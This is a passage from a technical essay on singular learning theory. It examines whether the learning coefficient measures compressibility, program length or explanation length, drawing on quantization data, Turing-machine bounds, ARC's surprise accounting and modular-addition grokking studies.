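The excluded checkpoints would have been a harder test. *When Flat Minima Fail* (Armstrong, 2026) measured the effect of 4-bit rounding at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M. The table converts its results to nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

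| Training step | Learning rate (% of maximum) | Perplexity before rounding | Rise in loss from 4-bit rounding (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91 | 35.7 | 0.09 |
| 70,000 | 57 | 33.7 | 0.11 |
| 83,000 | 44 | 34.4 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 34.0 | 0.39 |
| 120,000 | 16 | 34.9 | 0.95 |
| 143,000 | 10 | 35.3 | 1.82 |

Between steps 100,000 and 143,000, the damage from rounding grows almost fivefold while the perplexity changes by only 4%. 8-bit rounding never raises perplexity by more than 1%. Armstrong's method gives each group of 128 weights its own range, so his numbers cannot be converted directly into the critical levels of Urdshals and colleagues. Still, if the estimated LLC tracks compressibility, it should rise sharply over these steps, and a smooth continuation of its earlier trend would be evidence that it does not track compressibility. The apparent instability of the training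 runs is a reason to treat these checkpoints separately, but compressibility also changes most over these steps.

To remove the effect of training time, we would need to compare networks at the same step. *PolyPythias* (2025) makes this possible by adding 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, giving ten runs at each of five model sizes. Compressibility seems to vary between such runs. In a small test described in the forum thread *Don't assume your final checkpoint is the best one to quantize*, 4-bit rounding at step 84,000 raised the loss of three 160M models by 0.26, 0.43 and 0.51 nats.

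Researchers could estimate the LLC of all ten runs of one size at a fixed step and correlate the estimates with the critical levels. With only ten runs, a correlation below about 0.63 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, so combining the results for all five sizes would help.

Changing the learning-rate schedule would also test the relation between the estimated coefficient and compressibility. If the estimate tracks compressibility, then in the runs of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues it should jump whenever the learning rate falls and end at a similar value for short and long runs. If it mainly tracks the amount of training, it should be higher after the longer runs.

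Armstrong compared networks at the same training step by continuing to train Pythia-160M from step 70,000 to step 100,000 under different learning-rate schedules, with three runs for each. Under the original schedule, 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 12.3% on average. When the learning rate periodically returned to its maximum, the rise was 16.7%, although the perplexities before rounding were almost the same, at 44.0 and 44.1. If networks with a larger estimated LLC compress less, the estimate should be higher for the runs with restarts. In each of these comparisons, researchers would also need to measure total curvature to see whether the estimated LLC predicts anything about compressibility that curvature does not.

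## Is the coefficient a measure of program length?

Rounding and factorization are two ways to shorten the description of a network, and a cleverer method might shorten it further. The limit is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer (a machine that can run any program). No algorithm can compute this length for every object. Switching to another universal computer changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one computer simulate the other.

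The theorem relating λ to Kolmogorov complexity shows that if a short program can do the same job as the network, λ must be small. It doesn't show that a small λ implies such a program exists, which would have to be true if λ measured Kolmogorov complexity.

### A space of noisy programs

A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols and follows a table. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading, the table lists a symbol to write, a state to enter and a direction to move (left, right or stay). There are only finitely many tables of a given size, so they don't form a continuous space in which a volume could shrink. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, construct such a space by replacing each item in the table with a probability distribution. A universal machine runs the table and makes a new random draw every time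 it looks up an item. An ordinary program is a corner of this space, where every distribution puts all its probability on one option.

A noisy table w and an input x give a distribution over outputs, p(y|x, w), as a network does, so the loss and λ have their usual definitions. With N symbols and M states, the table has MN rows. Each row has M + N free probabilities: N − 1 for the symbol, M − 1 for the state and 2 for the direction.

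Now take a problem q with one correct output for each input. For each machine that solves it, multiply the number of symbols the machine uses by the number of states it uses, and let 𝔠(q) be the smallest such product. Clift and colleagues call 𝔠(q) the Kolmogorov complexity of the problem and state that

λ ≤ ½(M + N)𝔠(q).

Here λ is the global coefficient. The name fits because 𝔠(q) matches the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of a string, up to a constant factor, when the task is to write that string on an empty tape and the machine has enough time.

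The proof starts from the smallest machine that solves the problem. This machine never reads the rows for symbols and states it does not use, so those rows can contain anything. At most 𝔠(q) rows matter, each of these rows has M + N parameters, and each parameter adds at most ½ to λ.

The ½ is valid only if the loss rises quadratically, and in the 2021 model it can rise linearly. Suppose a wrong draw has probability w and makes the output wrong. The loss is then −log(1 − w), which is about w when w is small. Since w cannot be negative, the values with loss below ε form an interval of length about ε, and the parameter adds 1 to λ. *Programs as Singularities* mixes a little random noise into both the correct outputs and the model's outputs, which makes the loss proportional to w². The inequality holds for this version, but for the original model the same argument supports only a bound twice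 as large.

Suppose the space allows ten symbols and ten states, and a machine with three symbols and two states solves the problem. Then λ is at most ½ · 20 · 6 = 60, while a regular model with the same 2,000 parameters would have λ = 1,000. The same inequality implies that any solution to a problem with λ = 300 has at least 30 rows, so a large coefficient rules out short programs. A small coefficient does not guarantee a short program, because the inequality allows a problem with λ = 60 to need anything from 6 rows to all 100.

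The bound also depends on the size of the space. Allowing twenty symbols and twenty states raises it from 60 to 120 for the same six-row program, because each table entry then has more wrong alternatives.

Clift and colleagues estimated λ for two small problems. In the first, detectA, the machine must accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A. It has three symbols (A, B and blank), two states and 30 parameters. All the symbols and states are in use, so 𝔠(q) is 6 and the inequality gives λ ≤ 15, which is no better than the bound for a regular model. Their estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the length of the strings and the sampling temperature. In the second problem, the machine must accept strings with equally many As and Bs. The solution they describe has 24 rows, and the estimates ranged from 3.9 to 4.4. They present the detectA estimates as rough, but the coefficient was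 not visibly larger for a table four times as long.

### How a program's structure affects the loss

*Programs as Singularities* explains such small values by counting errors. Start from a correct program and consider one possible wrong draw i, such as reading "accept" where the table says "reject". For each input x, let g_i(x) be the number of places in the run where a single error of this kind would make the output wrong. The paper replaces the loss with the average squared chance of a wrong output, which has the same λ. The second derivative of this function with respect to the probabilities of errors i and j is then

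2 × average over inputs of g_i(x) · g_j(x).

Counts of runs with several errors similarly determine the higher derivatives, so together the counts determine the whole shape of the loss near the program.

These counts reflect some features of a program. Suppose a program first sorts its inputs into two kinds and then handles each kind with its own rows. An error in the rows for one kind never affects an input of the other kind. If errors i and j are in rows for different kinds, g_i(x) · g_j(x) is therefore zero for every input x, so the Hessian has a block of zeros. The Hessian has full rank only if no error's counts are a weighted sum of the other errors' counts.

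The paper's example is a program for detectA that moves right past Bs and accepts when it reaches an A. The program runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Of the 30 possible wrong draws, six can each make the output wrong on their own.

We can use this result to bound λ for the program. The first step uses only the rows for A and B in the starting state, which have ten parameters. The second step affects the output only through the state it enters, which depends on four more. The other 16 parameters are free. To keep the loss below ε, the probability of a wrong output must be at most of order √ε. Six of the 14 possible errors can each cause a wrong output on their own, so their probabilities must also be at most of order √ε, and each adds ½ to λ. The other eight cause a wrong output only in combination with another error, so their probabilities can be as large as order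 ε^(1/4), and each adds at most ¼. λ is therefore between 3 and 5, far below the 15 of a regular model with 30 parameters, even though the program uses all three symbols and both states.

A single number cannot record all of this structure. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) study a matrix of susceptibilities with one row per input and one column per part of the table. Each entry measures how the loss associated with that part responds when the input becomes slightly more common. They prove that if accepted and rejected inputs pass through separate intermediate states, certain blocks of the matrix have rank at most 2. They also prove that if swapping certain symbols and states leaves a program unchanged, its matrix is unchanged by the corresponding swap of rows and columns.

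They tested the first theorem on 38,019 finite automata, machines that only read and always move right. All had tables of the same size and gave the same answers on the test strings. The estimated ranks agreed with the theorem, and within this set only the machines with separate paths had such low-rank blocks. So the loss landscape can reveal differences between programs even when their outputs and table sizes match. But the theorems concern susceptibilities and give no formula for λ.

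### A longer program with a smaller coefficient

Error correction can lower λ while making a program longer. Suppose a program's answer depends on one stored bit, and each reading of the bit is wrong with probability w. If the program reads the bit once, the chance of a wrong answer is w, the loss is proportional to w², and λ = ½. If it reads the bit three times and takes a majority vote, the answer is wrong only when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3w² − 2w³. The loss is then proportional to w⁴ for small w, and λ = ¼. The vote takes extra instructions, but the program tolerates a much larger w. At w = 0.01, its chance of a wrong answer is about 0.0003.

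Redundancy does not always reduce λ. A program could instead store three copies of the bit in separate cells, with error probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃, and read each copy once. The vote then fails with probability about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. This stays below √ε when all three probabilities are at most of order ε^(1/4), which gives a volume of order ε^(3/4). Settings where one probability is larger and the other two are smaller add a volume of the same order, so λ = ¾.

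| Design | Chance of a wrong answer | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, read once | w | 1/2 |
| One cell, read three times | about 3w² | 1/4 |
| One cell, read five times | about 10w³ | 1/6 |
| Three cells, each read once | about w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ | 3/4 |

*Programs as Singularities* proves a general version. Choose d possible wrong draws and assume that no others can occur. If the program gives the right output despite any C of these errors, then

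λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

All four designs in the table reach this bound. For example, the three cells have d = 3 and C = 1. The theorem does not cover the full space of noisy programs, because an error in the last step can change the output and no later step can correct it. The instructions that carry out the vote can also fail.

We can allow for such failures in a larger example. Suppose a program has 20 cells, reads each once, and gives a wrong output on some input if any one reading is wrong. Its λ is 10. A longer version reads each cell three times and takes a vote. The voting routine adds six unprotected cells. The original cells now add at most ¼ each to λ and the new ones at most ½ each, so λ is at most 8. With a million samples, the leading term of the code length falls from 199 bits to at most 159, even though the program is 30% longer. If the voting routine needed 12 cells, the bound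 would be 11, and the longer program might have no advantage.

Among programs that fit the data equally well, a Bayesian posterior eventually favours the one with the smallest λ, which in this example is the longer one. The longer program must also finish within the fixed number of steps the model allows. The theorem does not address whether gradient descent gives neural networks this kind of redundancy.

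### The same function in different parameters

As the fair-coin models in the first section showed, λ also depends on how a model's parameters produce its functions. A proposed counterexample to treating λ as a measure of simplicity is the following model of polynomials, which has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1). Expressing the constant in the model takes five non-zero parameters, while expressing x⁴ takes only one. Because x⁴ leaves more parameters unused, it supposedly has the smaller λ, even though most people would call the constant simpler.

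The two solutions have the same λ. If (1, 1) is the only data point, the loss depends only on f(1), which changes at a constant rate with θ₁, so λ is ½ at every solution. If the data determine the whole polynomial, each of its five coefficients adds ½. A coefficient that should be zero contributes a squared product such as θ₂²θ₃² to the loss, which has λ = ½ however many factors there are, as the first section showed. The total is 5/2 for both functions, but when all the idle parameters are zero, the multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. This difference favours x⁴ by about 15 bits for a million samples.

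The objection does work if we replace the products with powers:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵.

A coefficient θᵏ that should be zero now contributes θ^(2k) to the loss and adds 1/(2k) to λ, while a non-zero coefficient still adds ½. For x⁴, the total is ½ + ¼ + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10, or about 1.14. For the constant, it is ½ + ¼ + 1/6 + 1/8 + ½, or about 1.54. If we reverse the order of the powers, so that the first term is θ₁⁵x⁴ and the last is θ₅, the two values swap. Both models contain the same two functions, so λ does not measure which function is simpler in any sense independent of the model.

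This is consistent with singular learning theory, which defines λ for a distribution within a particular model. Kolmogorov complexity counts the bits needed to specify a program from scratch, whereas λ describes how many more bits are needed to refine a nearly right solution in a given parameter space. A complicated function could therefore need few additional bits in some models.

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal computer, but that choice changes it by at most a constant. Switching between the two polynomial models changes the factor in front of log n, so the effect on the code length grows with the amount of data. Clift and colleagues suggest making use of this dependence by adding built-in subroutines to the universal machine, which would change λ and might make solutions easier to find.

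To explain why neural networks favour simple functions, we therefore need a separate argument that their architectures give simple functions small coefficients. The ReLU network from the first section offers some support, since in that network a function that leaves neurons unused has a smaller λ than one that needs them all. The theory's general assumptions cannot explain why simple functions would have small coefficients, because the polynomial models satisfy those assumptions too.

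### Program length and the size of the weights

For some networks, the size of the weights has a closer connection to program length than λ does. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies looped transformers, which apply the same block again and again while their memory grows. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ and has a limited size. Let K(f) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function f. Among all such networks that compute f, the smallest possible value of

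Σ |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ

is asymptotically K(f)/log₂ K(f), meaning that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The power p can be 2, as in ordinary weight decay.

Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, and its position in the weight matrices can encode about log₂ K(f) bits. If the formula were already accurate for a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the smallest network would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ.

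Unlike the inequality for Turing machines, this result works in both directions, because a small minimum norm implies a short program and vice versa. But the minimum is taken over networks of any width, and a trained network that computes the same function could have a much larger norm. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that Bayesian posteriors under common priors, such as a Gaussian, do not reproduce the preference for short programs. The result therefore gives no reason to expect λ, which describes how such posteriors behave, to follow program length.

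### From parameter volume to a bound on prediction

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) connects networks to programs through volume, without using the exponent λ. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by averaging over all programs. The method gives shorter programs more initial weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No computer can carry it out, so Bushnaq limits it to programs of T bits that run within fixed limits on time and memory.

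Every string of T bits gets the same initial weight, but shorter programs get more total weight. A program that needs only ℓ bits leaves the other T − ℓ free, so it accounts for a share 2^(−ℓ) of all strings; the free bits play the same role as a network's idle parameters. The total prediction loss in bits is therefore at most the length of any program in the set plus that program's own loss.

The bound for networks has the same form. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over a cube of parameter settings and predicts N binary labels in turn, updating after each one. For any setting w* in the cube and any tolerance ε, its expected total loss in bits satisfies

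loss of the learner ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + loss of w*.

C(w*, ε) replaces λ log n. It is −log₂ of the fraction of the cube filled by settings that nearly match w*. A setting nearly matches w* if, for every possible input, the log-probability it gives each of the two labels is within ε bits of the one w* gives.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is the average, over the cube, of the probability that each setting gives it. Replacing this probability with zero for every setting that doesn't nearly match w* can only lower the average. The remaining settings make up a fraction 2^(−C) of the cube, and each gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it. Taking minus the logarithm gives the bound. For example, if C is 10,000 bits at ε = 0.001, then over a million labels the learner's total loss is at most 11,000 bits more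 than that of w*, or 0.011 bits per label.

The derivation assumes exact Bayesian updating and labels that come from some probabilistic program. It uses a uniform prior for convenience, but a Gaussian would also work. Bushnaq does not assume that the inputs are independent or come from one distribution, so the bound still holds if a classifier learns from outdoor photographs and then labels indoor ones. The bound also holds for every N, whereas λ log n describes only the limit of large n.

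This generality makes C larger. C counts only settings that stay close to w* on every input, while the volume V(ε) that defines λ includes every setting whose average excess loss is below ε. Bushnaq guesses that C is usually smaller than −log₂ V(ε). But if w* matches the true distribution, C is at least as large as −log₂ V(ε), because every setting that counts towards C also counts towards V(ε).

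Even in a regular model, C grows twice as fast as −log₂ V(ε) as ε shrinks. A small change in a parameter changes the log-probabilities in proportion to its size, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. With d parameters, C therefore grows like d · log₂(1/ε), and −log₂ V(ε) grows like half that. With the best ε, the bound on the extra loss is about d · log N, whereas the coding theorem gives (d/2) log N.

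Bushnaq leaves open whether C generally grows in proportion to log₂(1/ε) as ε shrinks, with a factor analogous to λ, and whether SGLD could estimate C. An estimate would have to account for every possible input, including those absent from the training data.

Two conjectures would connect C to program length. The first is that a bounded Solomonoff learner can predict about as well as a network, with a penalty of C(w*, ε) plus the length of a program that runs the architecture. If so, a network with a large volume of equivalent settings would in effect have a short program. The inequality for Turing machines lacks this direction. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true.

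The second conjecture is that every short program has a correspondingly large volume in the network's parameter space. Bushnaq doesn't expect this to hold for every architecture and gives polynomials as a likely counterexample. It might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal computer with limited time and memory, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. The difficulty is stopping unused parameters from interfering with the simulated program, whatever values they take. Bushnaq's attempts so far multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one. If that factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would be guaranteed only a 2^(−2,000) share of the parameter space, compared with a 2^(−1,000) share of the strings in bounded Solomonoff induction.

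## Does the coefficient say how long an explanation must be?

A reader may learn nothing about how a network works from a short program that reproduces it. Setting a minimum length for explanations requires a further claim about what an explanation must contain. Bushnaq and colleagues came close to such a claim when they conjectured that a representation with no redundant parameters that captures all of a network's behaviour up to a tolerance ε needs as many parameters as the effective parameter count. If an explanation has to specify such a representation, researchers could estimate the explanation's length before finding it.

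### The effective-parameter conjecture

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two of the weight matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product. If the head has 64 dimensions and the transformer has 768, these matrices contain 98,304 weights in total. As with neighbouring layers of a deep linear network, 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these weights are redundant, so describing the product takes only 94,208 numbers. If a small change to any of these numbers changes the network's output, the effective parameter count is also 94,208 at small tolerances.

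Some redundancy depends on the data. Suppose the activations of a layer's 100 neurons span only 60 dimensions on the training inputs. Each neuron in the next layer then has 40 independent combinations of incoming weights that don't affect its input on this data. If the next layer also has 100 neurons, it has 4,000 free parameters in total, and representing the activations with 60 coordinates would remove them all.

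The conjecture cannot hold exactly for every model. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 1/2 + w²/4. At w = 0, where the coin is fair, this model has an effective parameter count of 1/2, but any representation must have a whole number of parameters. Replacing w with the coin's bias removes the effect of the squaring but still leaves one parameter. The conjecture is more plausible when the behavioural loss rises quadratically in some directions and stays flat in the rest, because the effective parameter count is then the number of directions in which the loss rises.

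The length of a description depends on the precision of its parameters as well as their number, since the digits of a single number could encode a whole book. At tolerance ε, a quadratic direction needs a precision of about √ε, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. For the attention head, a tolerance of one in a million means about 10 bits per number, or 940,000 bits in total.

### From specifying a network to explaining it

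Suppose the parameter settings that reproduce a network's outputs to within ε fill a fraction 2^(−1,000) of the agreed parameter region. A 1,000-bit codeword can then specify a network that behaves this way. A reader with a complete explanation should be able to work out the outputs to within ε, so the explanation has to distinguish this network from every network that behaves differently. If that takes 1,000 bits, the explanation is at least 1,000 bits long.

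This argument works only if the explanation specifies the network's behaviour to the same tolerance and on the same inputs as the codeword does, and if the reader already knows the architecture. The last step also assumes that no other description is shorter than the codeword, which the coding theorem does not establish.

We also need a way to measure explanations in bits. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, proposes one in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). The measure counts the bits for the facts that an explanation assumes, then adds the bits of surprise that remain in the behaviour once we know the explanation. The total resembles the length of a two-part code.

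ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 heads in a row, or 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. Since an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, this reduces the total of explanation and remaining surprise to 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Checking this takes 22 more bits and leaves no surprise, for a total of 23.

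Specifying the whole circuit would take 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT gate could go. The explanation is shorter because it holds whatever gates the first half contains. Stating only that the circuit always outputs TRUE takes even fewer bits. So the length depends on whether we want to know what the circuit does, why it does it, or how to rebuild it.

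### Labels from a seed

A pseudo-random generator is a short program that turns a seed into a long, random-looking sequence. Suppose we use one to produce binary labels for 10,000 unrelated inputs, then train a network to reproduce them. The network does not run the generator, so it has to store the labels. If small weight changes can move each output independently, each output adds 1/2 to λ_B, so the effective parameter count is 10,000 and the codeword grows by 5,000 bits whenever the tolerance halves.

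Even a codeword that only has to get the labels right will usually need about 10,000 bits. Fewer than one list in a million can have a codeword more than 20 bits shorter than that, just as with runs of fair coin tosses. A generator with a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2^128 lists, and in principle all of them could have codewords that short. But a good generator's lists pass every practical test for randomness, so there is little reason to expect a network to store them more easily than truly random lists.

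If the generator's program takes 2,000 bits, the program and its 128-bit seed describe all the labels in 2,128 bits. An explanation can therefore be shorter than the code length, even when every label constrains the network.

The short description can be hard to find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates the structure that an observer with limited computing power can detect from what it calls time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable to that observer. To someone who cannot feasibly recover the seed, the labels look like 10,000 random bits. Under ARC's method, a lookup table counts as an explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise, and a researcher who studied only this network would probably settle for the table.

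The short description also leaves out information that the codeword contains at a fine tolerance. The network might give one correct label a probability of 0.99 and another 0.98, with no pattern to the differences. An explanation that reproduced these probabilities would need a number for each label, and would get longer as the tolerance fell, as the codeword does. It would still not show where in the weights the network stores each label.

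### What the reader has to know

The code of Urdshals and colleagues relies on the receiver already having the network's architecture. A reader who doesn't know the architecture needs a longer explanation.

A ten-parameter network from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small models for interpretability research, shows how much a bit count can leave out. The network takes two numbers in sequence and outputs which is smaller, with about one error in 13,000. ARC explains this accuracy in about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in four regions of the input space takes another 4 bits. The other 22 bits record that two pairs of coefficients are equal to within one part in 2^11.

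Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text. ARC's explanation takes several paragraphs, because the reader has to learn how the network combines its inputs and follow a proof that its output is linear within each region. ARC counts these steps as zero bits because they hold for any weights. This makes sense for measuring how much the explanation depends on the trained network, but a person still has to read the steps.

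Explaining why a network is accurate can take more bits than specifying its weights. ARC's method for the ten-parameter network checks the linear regions almost one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, the checks would add up to far more bits than the weights contain. ARC defines a full understanding as an explanation with no more bits of surprise than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. The bits of optimisation can't exceed the size of the weights in bits, so ARC would not call such an explanation a full understanding.

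Formal proofs involve a similar difficulty. ARC describes work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who wrote several proofs that a small transformer reaches at least a certain accuracy. Checking every input gave the tightest guarantee but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A proof has to account for every interaction between parts of the network, including those irrelevant to its accuracy, but specifying the weights doesn't require this reasoning.

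### Explanations of part of the behaviour

Most explanations of networks are incomplete. ARC also studied a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One of them tracks how far the latest number exceeds the previous maximum. ARC then built a network by hand that uses such quantities and reaches 99% accuracy, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.

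The statement about that one neuron is useful and takes only a few bits, but it does not explain most of the network's behaviour. A partial explanation can be as short as we like. The coefficient could limit the length only of explanations that cover all the behaviour, and ARC does not have such an explanation for this network.

The length of an explanation also depends on which inputs it must cover. Suppose a network memorises 40% of the addition table for the numbers 0 to 52, with sums taken modulo 53. The behavioural loss measures the network's answers only on the roughly 1,124 pairs in the training set. Listing its answers to the other 1,685 pairs could take another 9,650 bits. If the network has learned the addition rule instead, the rule gives those answers with no extra bits.

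### Networks that learn to add

Modular addition is a good test because researchers know a lot about how networks do it. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the full table has p² entries but that a single rule generates them all. A network can store the entries it has seen or learn the rule, and a good measure of complexity should have different values for these two solutions.

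In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that a trained transformer uses. For a given frequency k, the network places each number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle. It combines the positions of a and b to get the angle for a + b, then gives each possible answer c a score of about cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer. A network usually has several such circuits with different frequencies, which together widen the gap between the correct answer's score and the others.

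In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) used the SGLD method of Lau and colleagues to estimate the LLC of single-layer networks trained on this task. They averaged five runs for each prime up to p = 53. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on random commutative operations, which have no rule to learn except that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The training set contained 80% of the table.

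For networks that learned to add, the estimate was close to 8p. For networks that memorised a random operation, it was close to 0.8p² plus a constant, at least for tables with up to 25 numbers. Larger random tables fitted the quadratic less well, which Panickssery and Vaintrob attributed to the networks being too small to memorise them. At p = 23, the formulas give 184 for addition and about 423 for the random operation, leaving out the constant.

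The estimates therefore grow as expected, but their absolute size is less certain. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimate is 8p, twice the 4p they give as the smallest effective dimension of a network that adds. They suggest that acceptable solutions may need at least two circuits. The gap could also be larger, because they write the volume law as ε^(d/2) and call d the learning coefficient, while the estimator returns the exponent, d/2. If they did not double its output, their estimate means that d is 16p, four times the theoretical value.

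The figure of 0.8p² matches the number of training pairs, but this does not establish the constant for memorising networks. The operation is commutative, so when p = 25, the 500 training pairs contain only about 308 different facts.

The number of circuits hardly affected the estimates. At p = 53, networks learned between four and seven circuits, and their estimates were within about 10% of each other. A full account of the mechanism would have to mention every circuit, so it would be longer for a network with seven than for one with four. Error correction can similarly lengthen a program without raising its coefficient.

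The length of an explanation also grows more slowly with p than the coefficient does. To explain a network that adds, we can state the general rule, the value of p and the frequencies. Each frequency is a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2, so five of them take 17 bits at p = 23 and 24 bits at p = 53. Over the same range, the estimated coefficient rises from 184 to 424. The explanation grows only with the logarithm of p because one formula gives every position on a circle, while the network stores each position separately.

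A formula can even generate the weights. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) reports that Andrey Gromov derived exact weights for two-layer networks that add, and found that trained networks reach qualitatively similar solutions. But similar weights may not be close enough if the tolerance is small. If the trained positions deviate slightly from a perfect circle, an explanation that must reproduce these deviations needs a correction for each of the p numbers, so its length grows in proportion to p, as the coefficient does.

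Most random operations have no such shortcut. The table for a commutative operation on 25 numbers has 325 independent entries and takes about 1,500 bits to list. The length of the list grows slightly faster than p², so for these operations the coefficient and the explanation grow at nearly the same rate.

### The coefficient during grokking

The random operations and addition are different tasks, so a stricter test would compare a memorised and a general solution to the same task. Grokking makes this possible, because a network that groks fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise.

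Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tracked the estimated LLC through this process in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the table for p = 53, using 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted the training data, the estimate, which was computed only from training pairs, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed. Training accuracy barely changed during the fall, so better performance on the training data cannot easily explain it.

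This experiment gives some evidence that the estimate can differ usefully from total curvature. The two moved together until the networks generalised, but then the estimate kept falling while total curvature rose. A soft count of directions can do this because a direction far above the cutoff adds at most 1/2, however steep it becomes.

The absolute values are much less informative. Estimates for the same trained network varied by orders of magnitude when Cullen and colleagues changed only the localisation strength and the sampler's step size. They therefore kept those settings fixed and looked only at trends.

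They also derived formulas for the coefficient in networks where each hidden neuron squares its input and has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Each neuron's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing its contribution, so K neurons in general position give λ = K(3p − 1)/2. For a memorising solution, they froze the incoming weights at random values and found that λ is at most pK/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the first formula gives 80,896 for the generalising solution, and the second gives at most 27,136 for the memorising one. If generalisation lowers the coefficient, the generalising solution should have the smaller value. Cullen and colleagues allow for trained networks that effectively use fewer distinct neurons, but the generalising value would fall below 27,136 only if the network effectively used at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons. Letting the incoming weights vary might also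 raise the memorising value.

The larger figure is too high to be the coefficient of the training loss, at least if that loss rises quadratically in every constrained direction. About 1,124 training pairs with 53 outputs each give about 59,600 values to match. If each value adds at most 1/2 to λ, then λ is at most about 29,800. So the evidence that generalisation lowers the coefficient comes from the measured fall in the estimate, and the formulas add little.

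The estimate at the end of training grew in proportion to both p and the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width learned to add. Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker effect of size. Their estimates were only slightly higher for a network more than three times as large as their smallest. The two studies used different networks and sampler settings, so it's hard to say which result would hold more widely.

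If Cullen and colleagues' result holds, the coefficient can grow while an explanation of the algorithm stays the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that the same periodic computation can occupy a small group of neurons or nearly the whole network, depending mainly on the learning rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks that look different all carry out one abstract algorithm. One short explanation could then cover networks with very different coefficients, because it would leave out how each network spreads the computation over its neurons.

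### Inherent and interpreted complexity

Vaintrob distinguishes a network's inherent complexity, measured by its free energy, from the complexity of people's interpretation of it. He argues that researchers should check whether the two agree. He thinks that in modular addition, the coefficient captures the known complexity very well as the modulus p grows.

This is the right comparison, and the experiments do separate linear from quadratic growth. But the theoretical value of 4p is a count of parameters in an idealised network. It would be consistent with two coordinates for each of the p inputs and each of the p answers, and a formula could generate all of these coordinates. The agreement between theory and experiment therefore supports the estimator and the parameter count more than it supports a link between the coefficient and the length of an explanation.

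A direct test would measure an explanation's length in bits, at a stated tolerance and for a reader who knows the architecture. It would then compare that length with the full length of the codeword, including the constant that λ leaves out. Neither modular addition study did this.

ARC's ten-parameter network allows a small version of the test. Its errors come from the two pairs of coefficients that are only nearly equal. The difference within each pair depends on some weights that don't affect the difference within the other, so the two differences can vary independently. Halving the permitted error rate requires both pairs to match twice as closely, which adds two bits to ARC's explanation. This closer match also divides the volume of acceptable weight settings by four, which adds two bits to the codeword.

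Here the explanation and the codeword grow at the same rate, but their total lengths could still differ. The other 18 bits of ARC's explanation record signs and comparisons, while the constant part of the codeword depends on the range of weights that sender and receiver have agreed on. Their growth rates also match only when the explanation is of the network's accuracy. Reproducing its exact probabilities could require specifying as many as six independent quantities instead of two, because two rescalings and a shift shared by both outputs make only four of the ten parameters redundant.

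## Can the coefficient show which parts of a network do what?

Explaining a network usually involves identifying what its parts do. In a language model, one attention head might look up the previous token while another matches brackets. A single coefficient for the whole network cannot distinguish these heads, but researchers can compute separate coefficients for individual heads or kinds of data and compare them.

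### One component, one kind of data

We can restrict the coefficient to a component by keeping all other weights at their trained values and measuring the volume of low-loss settings of the component's weights. If a head has λ = 50, a receiver who already has the rest of the network needs about 50 more bits to specify the head each time the tolerance halves. We can also restrict the coefficient to one kind of data, such as computer code, by measuring the loss only on that data.

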